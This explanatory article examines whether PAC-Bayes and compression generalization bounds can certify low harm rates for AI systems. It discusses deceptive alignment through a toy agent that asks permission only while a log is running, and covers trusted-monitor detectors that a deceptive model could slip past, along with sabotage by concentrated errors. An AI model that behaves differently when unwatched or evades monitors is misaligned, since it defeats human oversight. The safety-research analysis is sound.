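# Can PAC-Bayes and compression bounds turn assumptions about inductive bias into numerical limits on AI risk?

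## Background: average error, inductive bias and the hope for a number

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee that uses a trained model's error on a sample of data to limit its error on further data from the same source. PAC-Bayes bounds and compression bounds are two closely related families of these guarantees (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Both give tighter limits for simpler models, by a standard of simplicity chosen before looking at the data. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on PAC-Bayes bounds since the late 1990s, mostly to study ordinary prediction error. Some AI safety researchers would also like to use this mathematics to put a number on the risk that a trained system has picked up a goal that leads it to do harm.

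### Many models fit the same data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and each setting of the weights is a different model. Training searches through these settings. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. It ends at one setting, though many others would have fitted the examples just as well.

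Suppose a company trains a software agent to tidy its file servers, and a log records the agent's actions in every training session. The agent might learn to get the owner's permission before deleting any file (*always-ask*), or to get permission only when the log is running (*ask-when-logged*). Both rules produce the same behaviour in every training case, so scoring the agent on those cases can't show which rule it learned. The difference would appear only when the log was down, when an agent following *ask-when-logged* would delete files without permission.

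Several rules can fit the data equally well, and the training process determines which one the company ends up with. Its tendency to produce some of these rules rather than others is its inductive bias. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without any would have no reason to guess one way or the other about a case it had not seen. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) treats the existence of several equally good fits as a textbook example of what philosophers of science call underdetermination.

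An inductive bias can favor some solutions without ruling out any others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a polynomial with many terms, fitted with a heavier penalty on the higher-order terms. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is that line, although countless wigglier curves pass through the same points. The fit still uses the higher-order terms as needed when the data have real bends.

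Neural networks seem to behave similarly, even though nobody has written the penalty down. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. It does well on new digits, even though most functions that fit the training images would do badly. He explains this by saying that simple functions take up exponentially more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, and that gradient descent is approximately a random draw from the weights that fit the training data. The accuracy of that approximation is contested. One commenter on the post said the difference between gradient descent and random sampling matters much more than people realize.

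### What the number would be a number for

A loss is a score for a single output, with higher scores meaning worse outputs. The most important loss for safety is the harm loss, which is 1 when an output counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. A model's risk is its average loss over a stated distribution of inputs, so under the harm loss the risk is the rate of harm. Evaluators cannot observe the risk directly because they do not have all the inputs, but they can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the sample they have.

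To infer the risk from the empirical risk, the standard theory assumes that the sample is i.i.d., meaning that its examples are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution that defines the risk. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) describes such a sample as "typical examples" of what the machine will have to deal with later.

A bound then has the form "risk is at most empirical risk plus a margin", and it fails with probability at most delta, the confidence parameter. In Alquier's illustration, the risk is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The 0.99 refers to the random draw of the sample. If many analysts repeated the exercise on fresh samples, we should expect no more than about one in a hundred to get a false bound. The 0.99 is not the probability that this particular model is safe, and it has nothing to do with the model's goals.

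A bound on the error rate can be true but useless, and the literature calls such bounds vacuous. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a proof that it is below 1.3 adds nothing. A bound of 0.93 is hardly more useful on a task with ten equally common classes, because random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. A non-vacuous bound shows, at a minimum, that the model does better than guessing.

### Why counting parameters failed

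Older bounds on a model's risk depend on the size or flexibility of the whole set of models it came from, and they give absurd results for neural networks. In the textbook bound that Alquier proves for a finite set, the margin added to the training error grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the set. For an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights, stored at 32 bits each, and 50,000 training images, that margin is about 19, even though the risk cannot exceed 1.

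Subtler measures of flexibility might have done better, but an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made that look unlikely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they trained a network of exactly that size on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the correct labels, and without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the network fitted the training set perfectly and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network again fitted the training set perfectly, but it classified only 9.78% of new images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Any bound that depends only on the architecture and the amount of data has to hold for both networks. It must therefore allow for the gap of about 90 percentage points between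 training and test error that random labels produced, which makes it too loose to be useful for the network trained on correct labels.

### Charging for the model that training found

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by using a penalty that depends on the outcome of training rather than on every model that training could have produced. They need a prior, a distribution over models fixed before anyone sees the data, and a posterior, a distribution over models chosen afterwards that may be concentrated on a single one. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the prior need not be anybody's belief, and the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the posterior can come from optimizing the bound itself.

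The penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound is the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior departs from the prior. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a model's posterior weight and its prior weight, averaged over the posterior. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 1,024 models and the posterior sits on one of them, the divergence is 10 bits (about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms). If the posterior is spread evenly over four of them, it is 8 bits. The penalty is small when a learner fits the data well with a model to which the prior gave plenty of weight. In this sense, an inductive bias that suits the data should lead us to expect a smaller error on new data, according to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

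Compression bounds use a prior in which each extra bit of a model's description length halves the model's weight. The description length is the number of bits needed to write the model down in a code fixed in advance. Wilson notes that in practice one can save the model to disk and use the file size, with a small correction. Ask-when-logged is always-ask with a condition added. If the code needs 20 bits for that condition, ask-when-logged gets about a millionth of the prior weight of always-ask.

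Researchers dispute how much this achieves. Wilson argues that deep learning never required rethinking generalization, because frameworks of this kind are decades old and already cover networks that can memorize noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem, not a theorem. They add that simplicity depends on the code, since changing the encoding can make a short model long.

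These positions are more compatible than they sound. The guarantee is valid whatever the prior, and Wilson states that the prior need not resemble anything the training process uses, since a poor choice of prior only loosens the bound. So a small bound computed for an actual model holds without assuming that the world is simple. That assumption is needed to predict that a bound will be small, and to make any claim about a model nobody has measured yet, which is the kind of claim safety arguments tend to depend on.

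### The hope

A harmful learned goal is an objective acquired in training that would lead a model to cause harm in some circumstances, even if the model behaves well throughout training. MIT's *Week 3*, a session plan on this problem for research fellows, describes models that learn to follow cues that match reward in training but diverge from it in use. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its capabilities in a new situation but pursues a goal nobody intended. Ask-when-logged is a toy version of this problem, and a worrying one because the cue is whether anyone is watching. In the full version, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a system works out whether it is in training and behaves accordingly.

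Anyone who wants to deploy a powerful system may have to produce a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a stated setting. That argument has to cover the chance that the system has learned a harmful goal, and a figure for that chance can easily be no more than informed judgement. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* argues for such a figure for transformative AI, but a reader can find its reasons persuasive and still have no way to check the 1%.

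It would be much better to calculate. Suppose training strongly favours simple solutions, and suppose a harmful goal takes more bits to specify than the intended one. Then the harmful goal starts with a handicap that grows exponentially in the number of extra bits. If training really picked models in proportion to the weights in the file-server example, always-ask would beat ask-when-logged by about a million to one. (These are odds on which model training selects. A PAC-Bayes bound limits something else, the average loss of the model once it has been selected.)

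The hope has some support. Skalse, who is sceptical of much theorizing in this area, thinks that understanding inductive bias would be very useful for alignment, and suspects that differences between architectures could have a large effect on whether a model becomes goal-directed. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws a parallel with steam engines, where preventing disasters required a scientific understanding of the machine. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to bound the share of dangerous predictors that training can reach, under stated assumptions, although the safety it offers is relative to a Bayesian posterior and not to the truth about the world.

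Harmful goals may not be more complicated than good ones. In the file-server example the bad rule is more complicated, but only because it is the good rule plus a clause. Suppose the company's real deletion policy has forty exceptions. "Keep the log looking clean" might then be far shorter than the policy and agree with it in every logged session. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that a simplicity bias can favour deception when the true goal is complex, since a model can do well in training with a much simpler long-term goal. It adds that the argument fails if the true goal is easy to specify. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values are a bad case, because they have many contingent rules and edge cases that invite a simpler and possibly dangerous substitute. A strong simplicity bias could therefore raise the risk as easily as lower it, and to know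 which, one would have to know how long the competing goals are in the code that training implicitly uses.

### The doubt

Even with that settled, the bounds apply to average error on familiar inputs, while the event people fear is rare and happens in unfamiliar conditions. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton likewise argues that current alignment techniques are good at improving average behaviour on the training distribution but offer little assurance about the worst case.

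A low average error can still leave room for rare disasters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a very small failure rate turns into many failures when people use a system millions of times. At a harm rate of one in 100,000, ten million uses produce about a hundred harmful outputs. If one of those could be a catastrophe, the certified limit on the harm rate has to be many orders of magnitude lower to be reassuring.

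Unfamiliar conditions pose a worse problem, which a smaller bound would not fix. The log was always running in the company's training sessions, so the rate of unauthorized deletion under ask-when-logged is exactly zero over that distribution. A bound of one in a billion would hold for both ask-when-logged and always-ask, and a million more logged sessions would not help to distinguish them. Skalse concedes in the discussion under his post that classical learning theory offers only very limited conclusions about behaviour outside the training distribution.

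Careful researchers state this restriction in their certificates. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies automated judges that monitor a language model's outputs, provided that the model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution stay the same between certification and deployment. An agent that asks permission only because the log is running would satisfy such a condition until the log stopped.

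## Stating which probability is to be bounded

"The chance of harm from this model is below one in a thousand" is ambiguous. It could refer to the model's harm rate over a stated distribution of inputs, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole deployment, or the chance that a training run yields a model with a harmful goal. These probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude for the same system, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits only the harm rate.

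### Three probabilities for one agent

These probabilities can be far apart, as in this invented example for the file-server agent. Suppose training produces the bad rule, *ask-when-logged*, with probability 0.2 and *always-ask* otherwise. Suppose also that every session involves a deletion, that the log is down in one session in a thousand, and that this time the stated distribution includes those sessions. Under *ask-when-logged*, the agent's harm rate is 0.001, and the chance of at least one unauthorized deletion in 10,000 sessions is over 99.99%. Under *always-ask*, both are zero.

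A PAC-Bayes bound could put an upper limit on the 0.001, but it has no term for how often other training runs would have produced a different result. Getting the 0.2 would require probabilities for the different goals a system might have, which a PAC-Bayes prior need not supply. Researchers disagree about how likely harmful goals are. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) take no position on how likely they are, but treat them as a real possibility and ask how a developer could argue that a particular system does not have them.

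A model's harm rate carries some information about its goals. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a deceptively aligned model will sometimes misjudge whether it is in training, and that catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign model to take by accident. The deceptive model's catastrophe rate, even if tiny, should therefore be much higher than the benign model's. An evaluator who could measure such tiny rates could tell the two apart, but even billions of samples might not contain a catastrophe.

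When the posterior covers many models, the bound limits the harm rate averaged over all of them. A limit of 0.001 would be consistent with one model in a thousand doing harm every time. The analyst chose the posterior that sets the weights in this average, so one in a thousand is not the chance that training goes wrong. A company that deploys a single model should want a bound for that model.

Delta is easy to mistake for one of these probabilities because it is a small number attached to a safety claim. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a bound for language models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. Delta in its theorem is the chance of an unlucky draw of the training prompts and of the random noise used to generate answers. The analyst picks its value. Making delta a million times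 smaller widens the margin by about as much as making the model's description 20 bits longer, but it leaves the model unchanged and so does not make a harmful goal any less likely.

Delta still affects what the whole procedure can guarantee. If delta is 0.01, the certificate alone is not enough to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%.

### Turning harm into a loss

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, imagines an AI engineering assistant *M* that takes a project description *x* and suggests an action *M(x)*. For large-scale harm, the harm loss is the output of a catastrophe detector *C*, so the harm rate is the probability that *C(M(x))* = 1 when *x* is drawn from a stated distribution *D*. The Center calls a behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life counts, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian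 does not. A different definition of catastrophe would give a different harm rate for the same model.

The detector is often another language model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and had a judge model score each answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. For a bound to be valid, the analyst has to either fix a threshold like this before looking at the sample or widen the margin slightly to allow for choosing it afterward.

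A loss can also be graded, so that a nuisance scores 0.01 and a disaster scores 1. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues applies to any reward with a fixed range, but the margin grows in proportion to the range. If the loss counted deaths, from zero to eight billion, the margin would be eight billion times as wide as for a loss between 0 and 1. Rescaling the death count to that smaller range doesn't help, because a single death would then score about one eight-billionth, far less than the margin.

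A bound can apply to a different loss from the one that training reduced. Zhu and colleagues point out that their bound depends on a model only through its prior probability and its measured reward, not on how the model was found. They use this to bound accuracy on a task even when training optimizes a richer objective. A company could likewise train an agent to predict text and please its users, then score the finished agent with the harm loss and bound that loss. The complexity term would be the same. But a tight bound on the training loss would not limit harm unless someone had also shown that harmful outputs raise the training loss.

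### Who supplies the labels

A bound computed from a judge's labels limits the rate at which the judge flags outputs as harmful. The true harm rate is at most the flagged rate plus the rate of harmful outputs that the judge misses, which the bound does not cover. If the judge catches half of all harmful outputs, a bound of 0.001 on the flagged rate allows a true harm rate as high as 0.002. The bound puts no limit on any type of harm that the judge never catches.

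The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model as the detector. It would get more time than the stronger model, could query that model about each part of its action, could run its own experiments, and would flag whatever it did not understand. The Center thinks this could fail in two ways. The weaker model may have no chance of recognizing some catastrophic actions, and a deceptive model that could identify those actions could take them and still look benign. The weaker model might also raise so many false alarms that they would hide a deceptive model's rare slips.

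Buhl and colleagues get their labels from people, using debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer until the dispute narrows to a small point, which a human judge (or a model that imitates one) decides. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones will not, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their argument to secure. They also chose something easier to label, whether an answer is correct, so a separate argument has to show that a small rate of incorrect answers can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

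Sometimes a judge can't recognize harm from the output alone. Deleting a file is harmful only if the owner did not agree to it, so the judge also has to see the request, which is easy to arrange. Harm that no single output contains is harder to deal with. Buhl and colleagues worry about errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, such as a long series of research papers whose statements are technically true but subtly misleading.

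One remedy is to score something longer than a single output. Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to whole interactions of many turns, as long as the environment is deterministic or its randomness follows a fixed distribution. Angell and colleagues sketch a similar extension of their own method, using a simulated user. But scoring longer units leaves fewer examples, so a million actions grouped into sessions of 1,000 make only 1,000 examples. The margin in a bound like that of Zhu and colleagues shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so this grouping makes it about 32 times as wide. Grouping also fails to capture harm that builds up across sessions or becomes apparent only years later.

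### From a rate to a deployment

Suppose a bound limits the harm rate to *p* = 0.00072, and the model then makes *N* decisions on inputs from the same distribution. The expected number of harmful decisions is at most *pN*. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful decision is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Decisions (*N*) | Harmful decisions permitted, on average | Limit on the chance of at least one |
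|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 720 | practically 100% |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero, but the bound allows up to about 720 failures per million decisions. To keep the chance of any failure in a million decisions below 1%, the company would need a bound of about one in 100 million, roughly 70,000 times lower.

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure are close only when *pN* is well below 1. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and they treat the two quantities as approximately equal, at 1. The expected number is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

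Their experiment shows the same separation in real models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of the 313 requests, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. All of these requests asked for something harmful, so neither figure is a harm rate for ordinary use. The wording of a request also mattered a great deal. For one question put to the model Phi-4, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, and an ordinary paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. A harm rate therefore means little unless the stated distribution also specifies how users phrase their requests.

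Real deployments can involve far more than a million decisions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by late September 2026. If each user made only one request a week, a harm rate of 0.00072 would mean 864,000 harmful outputs every week.

Scale also lets a harmful model pass its tests and do damage later. The Alignment Research Center notes that a model usually spends more time in deployment than in training, so it could act catastrophically at a constant rate too low to show up in training but high enough to matter eventually. If one request in ten million led to a catastrophe, 100,000 test runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a week of 1.2 billion requests would contain about 120 catastrophes.

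Everything above except the expected count, *pN*, assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a shared fault makes all million decisions fail together with probability 0.00072. The expected count is still 720, but there is a 99.93% chance of no failures and a 0.07% chance of a million.

### When an average is the right target

Whether 720 failures matter depends on how much harm one of them can do. If the company backs up its file servers every hour, an unauthorized deletion wastes a little of someone's time, and it is sensible to control the average. If the agent can also delete the backups, the company cares whether the worst deletion ever happens.

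Buhl and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with applying this distinction to alignment in 2021. Low-stakes alignment is alignment averaged over many actions, when a few bad actions can't cause egregious harm by themselves. High-stakes alignment also covers a small number of worst-case actions.

Formally, a setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. If restoring a file costs $50 and the company retrains its agent after every 1,000 decisions, at most $50,000 is at risk between retrainings. Given a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall against an aligned one over *T* decisions would then grow only in proportion to ρ*k*√*T*, so the average shortfall per decision would shrink towards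 zero as *T* grows.

Buhl and colleagues try to build a low-stakes setting for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. Sabotaging the research would take at least *Z* bad actions. The developers must show that an agent with a known error rate can't take *Z* bad actions in one run.

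This last step depends on how errors are spread across runs as well as on the error rate. As a made-up example, suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.00072 and *Z* is 30. The agent then makes 7.2 errors per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about two in ten billion. But an agent with the same error rate could make no errors in 76% of its runs and exactly 30 in each of the others, which would give it enough bad actions for sabotage in 24% of its runs. Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest mistakes but a poor one for an agent with a harmful goal, which has a reason to concentrate its errors where they will do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible effect, but the calculation still depends on how the errors are spread.

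In a high-stakes setting *Z* may be 1, so a single error is too many, and a run with 7.2 expected errors almost certainly contains at least one even if errors are independent. Retraining during the work no longer helps either, because the first bad action may be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition, although an early system doing alignment research under careful controls plausibly could. For the high-stakes case, they suggest having the agent generate many candidate actions and checking them before it takes any, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem.

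## Choosing the prior and computing the complexity charge

Once a company has chosen a loss and a distribution, it can find the empirical risk by running the agent on the sample. The rest of the bound is the margin, whose size depends on the prior. The short proof shows that the prior has a more limited role than its name suggests.

### From one model to every model

Start with a single model *h* that the analyst picked before drawing the sample. Write *R*(*h*) for its risk under the harm loss and *r*(*h*) for its empirical risk on *m* independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities with a limited range, limits the chance that the sample flatters the model by *t* or more:

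Probability that *R*(*h*) ≥ *r*(*h*) + *t* is at most exp(−2*mt*²).

Alquier first shows that, for any positive number *u*, the average of exp(*um*(*R*(*h*) − *r*(*h*))) over all possible samples is at most exp(*mu*²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that *R*(*h*) exceeds *r*(*h*) by *t* or more is then at most exp(*mu*²/8 − *mut*). This limit is smallest when *u* = 4*t*, where it equals exp(−2*mt*²). With 10,000 sessions, the chance that *R*(*h*) exceeds *r*(*h*) by 0.02 or more is at most exp(−8), or about one in 3,000. Setting the limit equal to δ and solving for *t* gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2*m*)), which is 0.015 for the same 10,000 sessions when δ is 0.01.

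This argument fails for a trained model, because training used the sample to choose the model. Suppose a procedure uses ten examples to choose among 1,000 models, each of which is wrong half the time. Each model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If the models err independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. In that case, training will pick a model whose empirical risk is 0 but whose risk is 0.5.

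The remedy is to cover every model at once. The chance that the inequality fails for at least one model is no more than the sum of the chances that it fails for each, a step that mathematicians call the union bound. So the analyst has a total failure probability of δ to divide up. Equal shares lead to the textbook bound that gave absurd margins for image classifiers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, divide it in proportion to the prior, so that model *h* gets a failure probability of *P*(*h*)δ. Setting exp(−2*mt*²) equal to *P*(*h*)δ and solving for *t* gives each model its own margin:

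*R*(*h*) ≤ *r*(*h*) + √((ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*m*).

The prior weights sum to at most 1, so the shares sum to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality therefore holds for all the models at once, including the one training produces, whatever the training method. The proof assumes a finite set of models. Lotfi and colleagues point out that real networks meet this condition because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision.

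For the file-server agent, suppose *always-ask* has a prior weight of 2^−30 and *ask-when-logged*, with its extra 20-bit condition, has 2^−50. The company observes 10,000 logged sessions without an unauthorized deletion and sets δ to 0.01. The limit on the harm rate is 0.036 for *always-ask* and 0.044 for *ask-when-logged*. A millionfold difference in prior weight changes the limit by less than one percentage point because the formula takes the logarithm of the weight, divides it by twice the sample size and takes a square root. The limits therefore don't give million-to-one odds against the bad rule. Both limits are correct, since the true harm rate over logged sessions is zero for both rules.

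### The general bound and its tighter form

Alquier traces the first PAC-Bayes bounds to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998, and describes the whole family as a generalization of the union bound that also works for infinite sets of models. It lets the analyst spread a posterior *Q* over many models. McAllester's bound, in a modern version, holds for every *Q* at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

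*R*(*Q*) ≤ *r*(*Q*) + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln((2 + √(2*m*)) / δ)) / 2*m*).

Here *R*(*Q*) and *r*(*Q*) are averages over the posterior *Q*. If *Q* puts all its probability on a single model *h*, the KL divergence is ln 1/*P*(*h*), and the result matches the earlier formula except for a slightly larger logarithm.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, explain the divergence in terms of codes. If the prior gives 1,024 models equal weight, a posterior spread evenly over four of them takes a net 8 bits to encode rather than 10, because the choice among the four can carry two bits of another message.

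The square root is wasteful when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a fair coin would show, and a rare event varies much less than that. A tighter form, which bears the names of Matthias Seeger and John Langford, measures the gap between two error rates with the binary KL divergence:

kl(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The bound then reads:

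kl(*r*(*Q*)‖*R*(*Q*)) ≤ (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln((2 + √(2*m*)) / δ)) / *m*.

*R*(*Q*) is the only unknown in this inequality, and the limit is the largest value of *R*(*Q*) that satisfies it, which a computer can search for. When the empirical risk is zero, the left side is −ln(1 − *R*(*Q*)), so the limit is roughly equal to the right side, with no square root. For a single model with a prior weight of 2^−30, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the two forms compare as follows.

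| Empirical risk | Limit from the square-root form | Limit from the binary-KL form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.0030 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 0.15 | 0.189 | 0.179 |

An evaluation that finds no harmful outputs is in the first row, where the choice of formula matters more than the choice of prior. Even with a complexity charge of zero, the square-root form gives a limit of 0.022, seven times the limit that the binary-KL form gives with the full 30 bits. Switching from the square-root form to the binary-KL form lowers the limit much less at higher error rates. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* uses a formula that gives the same values as the binary-KL form, and reports that the square-root versions are looser by only about 0.015 on average for its safety classifiers, which mostly have error rates above 10%.

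### A prior made of code lengths

To use any of these formulas, the analyst needs an actual number for *P*(*h*). Work on compression bounds takes it from a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964:

*P*(*h*) = 2^−*K*(*h*) / *Z*.

*K*(*h*), the Kolmogorov complexity of the model, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in a programming language chosen beforehand. *Z* is the constant that makes the weights sum to 1. The programs must be prefix-free, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the terms 2^−*K*(*h*) then sum to at most 1, so *Z* is at most 1 and the charge for a single model is at most *K*(*h*) bits.

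No program can compute *K*(*h*) for every model *h*. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all possible models in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, but it would print a model that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

An upper limit on *K*(*h*) is enough for a bound. The analyst can use the length of any program that prints the model, since it is at least as long as the shortest such program. Overestimating the complexity makes the bound looser without making it false. The analyst could do without *K* and give each model a prior weight of 2 raised to the power of minus its code length, which Kraft's inequality also allows.

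The analyst has to fix the code before seeing the sample. Otherwise, the analyst could train a model with a billion weights and then choose a code in which the single bit 0 stands for that model.

### Eighty bits for an eight-billion-parameter classifier

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* includes an example based on Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier with eight billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe. The loss is 1 when the label is wrong. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and fits a small add-on, called an adaptor. The smallest adaptor has one adjustable number for each of the model's 32 layers. That number sets how far the adaptor shifts the layer's weights from their original values, in directions drawn at random beforehand.

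After training, the researchers round each of the adaptor's 32 numbers to −1, 0 or 1 times a scale. Each rounded number takes two bits, for a total of 64. All 32 layers share one 16-bit scale, which brings the adaptor to 80 bits. With a separate scale for each layer, the scales alone would take 512 bits and the whole adaptor 576.

A string of 80 bits doesn't show where it ends, so the decoder has to read its length first, and the length also takes up space. For a description of *L* bits, Proposition 2 of the paper gives a total charge of

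*L* + ⌊log₂ *L*⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ *L*⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For 80 bits this is 80 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 91 bits, or about 63 nats. For 576 bits it is 592 bits, or about 410 nats.

The difference matters when data are scarce. For the paper's smallest data set, which has 792 labelled examples, the square-root margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.21 with the shared scale and 0.51 with separate scales. A margin of 0.51 makes the bound vacuous for a yes-or-no label even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, because random guessing is wrong only half the time.

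The complexity charge in the paper's certificates covers slightly more than these 91 bits. The decoder also needs the seed that regenerates the random directions, and one bit to show whether the file is compressed. If the researchers try several configurations and report the best, the description must also identify which one they chose. This adds at most 5 bits here, and choosing among a thousand configurations would add only 10.

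### Why a wrong prior does not break the bound

The derivation neither assumes nor shows that training tends to find models with a high prior weight. The prior only divides δ among the models, and any division works if the shares sum to at most δ and the analyst sets them before drawing the sample.

Suppose two analysts certify the same file-server agent after 10,000 sessions without a harmful deletion. One expects training to find simple rules, and her prior gives the agent's rule a weight of 2^−30. The other expects convoluted rules, and his prior gives it 2^−3000. With δ = 0.01 and the binary-KL form, her limit is 0.0030 and his is 0.19. Both certificates are valid. He guessed badly about what training would find, and all he loses is precision. (If the company computes both limits and quotes the smaller, it owes one extra bit for the choice.)

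So the bound holds whether or not an assumption about inductive bias is correct. Every certificate computed with the Solomonoff prior would still hold even if neural networks had no preference for simplicity. A good guess about what training finds only makes the bound tighter.

The bound on harm is small if the trained model has a short description and a low empirical risk, both of which the analyst can measure directly. The claims that training favours simple models and that harmful goals are complex therefore don't help show that the bound is small. A short description also isn't evidence that a model's goals are good. If "keep the log looking clean" is shorter than the company's real deletion policy, the agent that follows it gets the smaller complexity charge and the tighter certificate. Nor does compressing one model successfully show that training picks models in proportion to the prior,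 which needs separate evidence.

A prior that depends on the sample breaks the bound. For example, an analyst could look at which of the 1,000 models that are each wrong half the time got all ten examples right, and then give that model a prior weight of 1. The reported charge would be zero, but the resulting guarantee would usually be false.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) gives a measured example of a better prior tightening a bound. The model being certified is a prompt that asks a language model whether a comment is hate speech. The prior weight of a prompt is the probability that a language model assigns to its wording. With no context, the complexity charge for "Does this input contain hate speech?" is 39.6 nats. The charge drops to 26.9 nats if the language model first reads a sentence explaining that the aim is to find labels for hate speech detection.

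With both results adjusted to the same number of examples, the limit on the error rate fell from 0.818 to 0.644. Part of that drop came from a lower training error in the second run (0.175 against 0.2). The test error was 0.145 in both cases, so the more informative prior brought the limit closer to the test error without changing the classifier. Both limits are still above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. When Madras and colleagues searched for a prompt that would minimize the limit, they found "Is this hate speech?", which had a complexity charge of 17.4 nats and gave a limit of 0.468.

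### Why the base model is free

The 80 bits in the classifier example exclude the eight billion weights of the base model because every candidate model contains the same base. The analyst only has to divide δ among the possible adaptors.

The base model must not depend on the sample. It can still encode a lot of information about the kind of data in the sample, which is why such a tiny adaptor is enough in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. The same rule applies to a classifier's written instructions. They can be left out of the description if someone wrote them beforehand, but they must be included if someone chose them for their score on the sample.

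A good starting point can lower the limit substantially. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to recognize whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. They used the same compressed training method from two starting points, neither of which added any bits to the complexity charge. Their upper limit on the error rate was 35.3% when they started from the pretrained model and 71.7% when they started from random weights, which is worse than the 50% they give for guessing.

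The limit applies to the complete classifier, because the analyst measures the empirical risk by running the base and the adaptor together. But the charge depends only on the adaptor, so a charge of 63 nats is not evidence that the base is simple or that it has no harmful goal. Suppose the file-server company buys a base model that already follows *ask-when-logged* and trains an 80-bit adaptor that makes its requests more polite. The charge is 63 nats, the same as if the base had followed *always-ask*.

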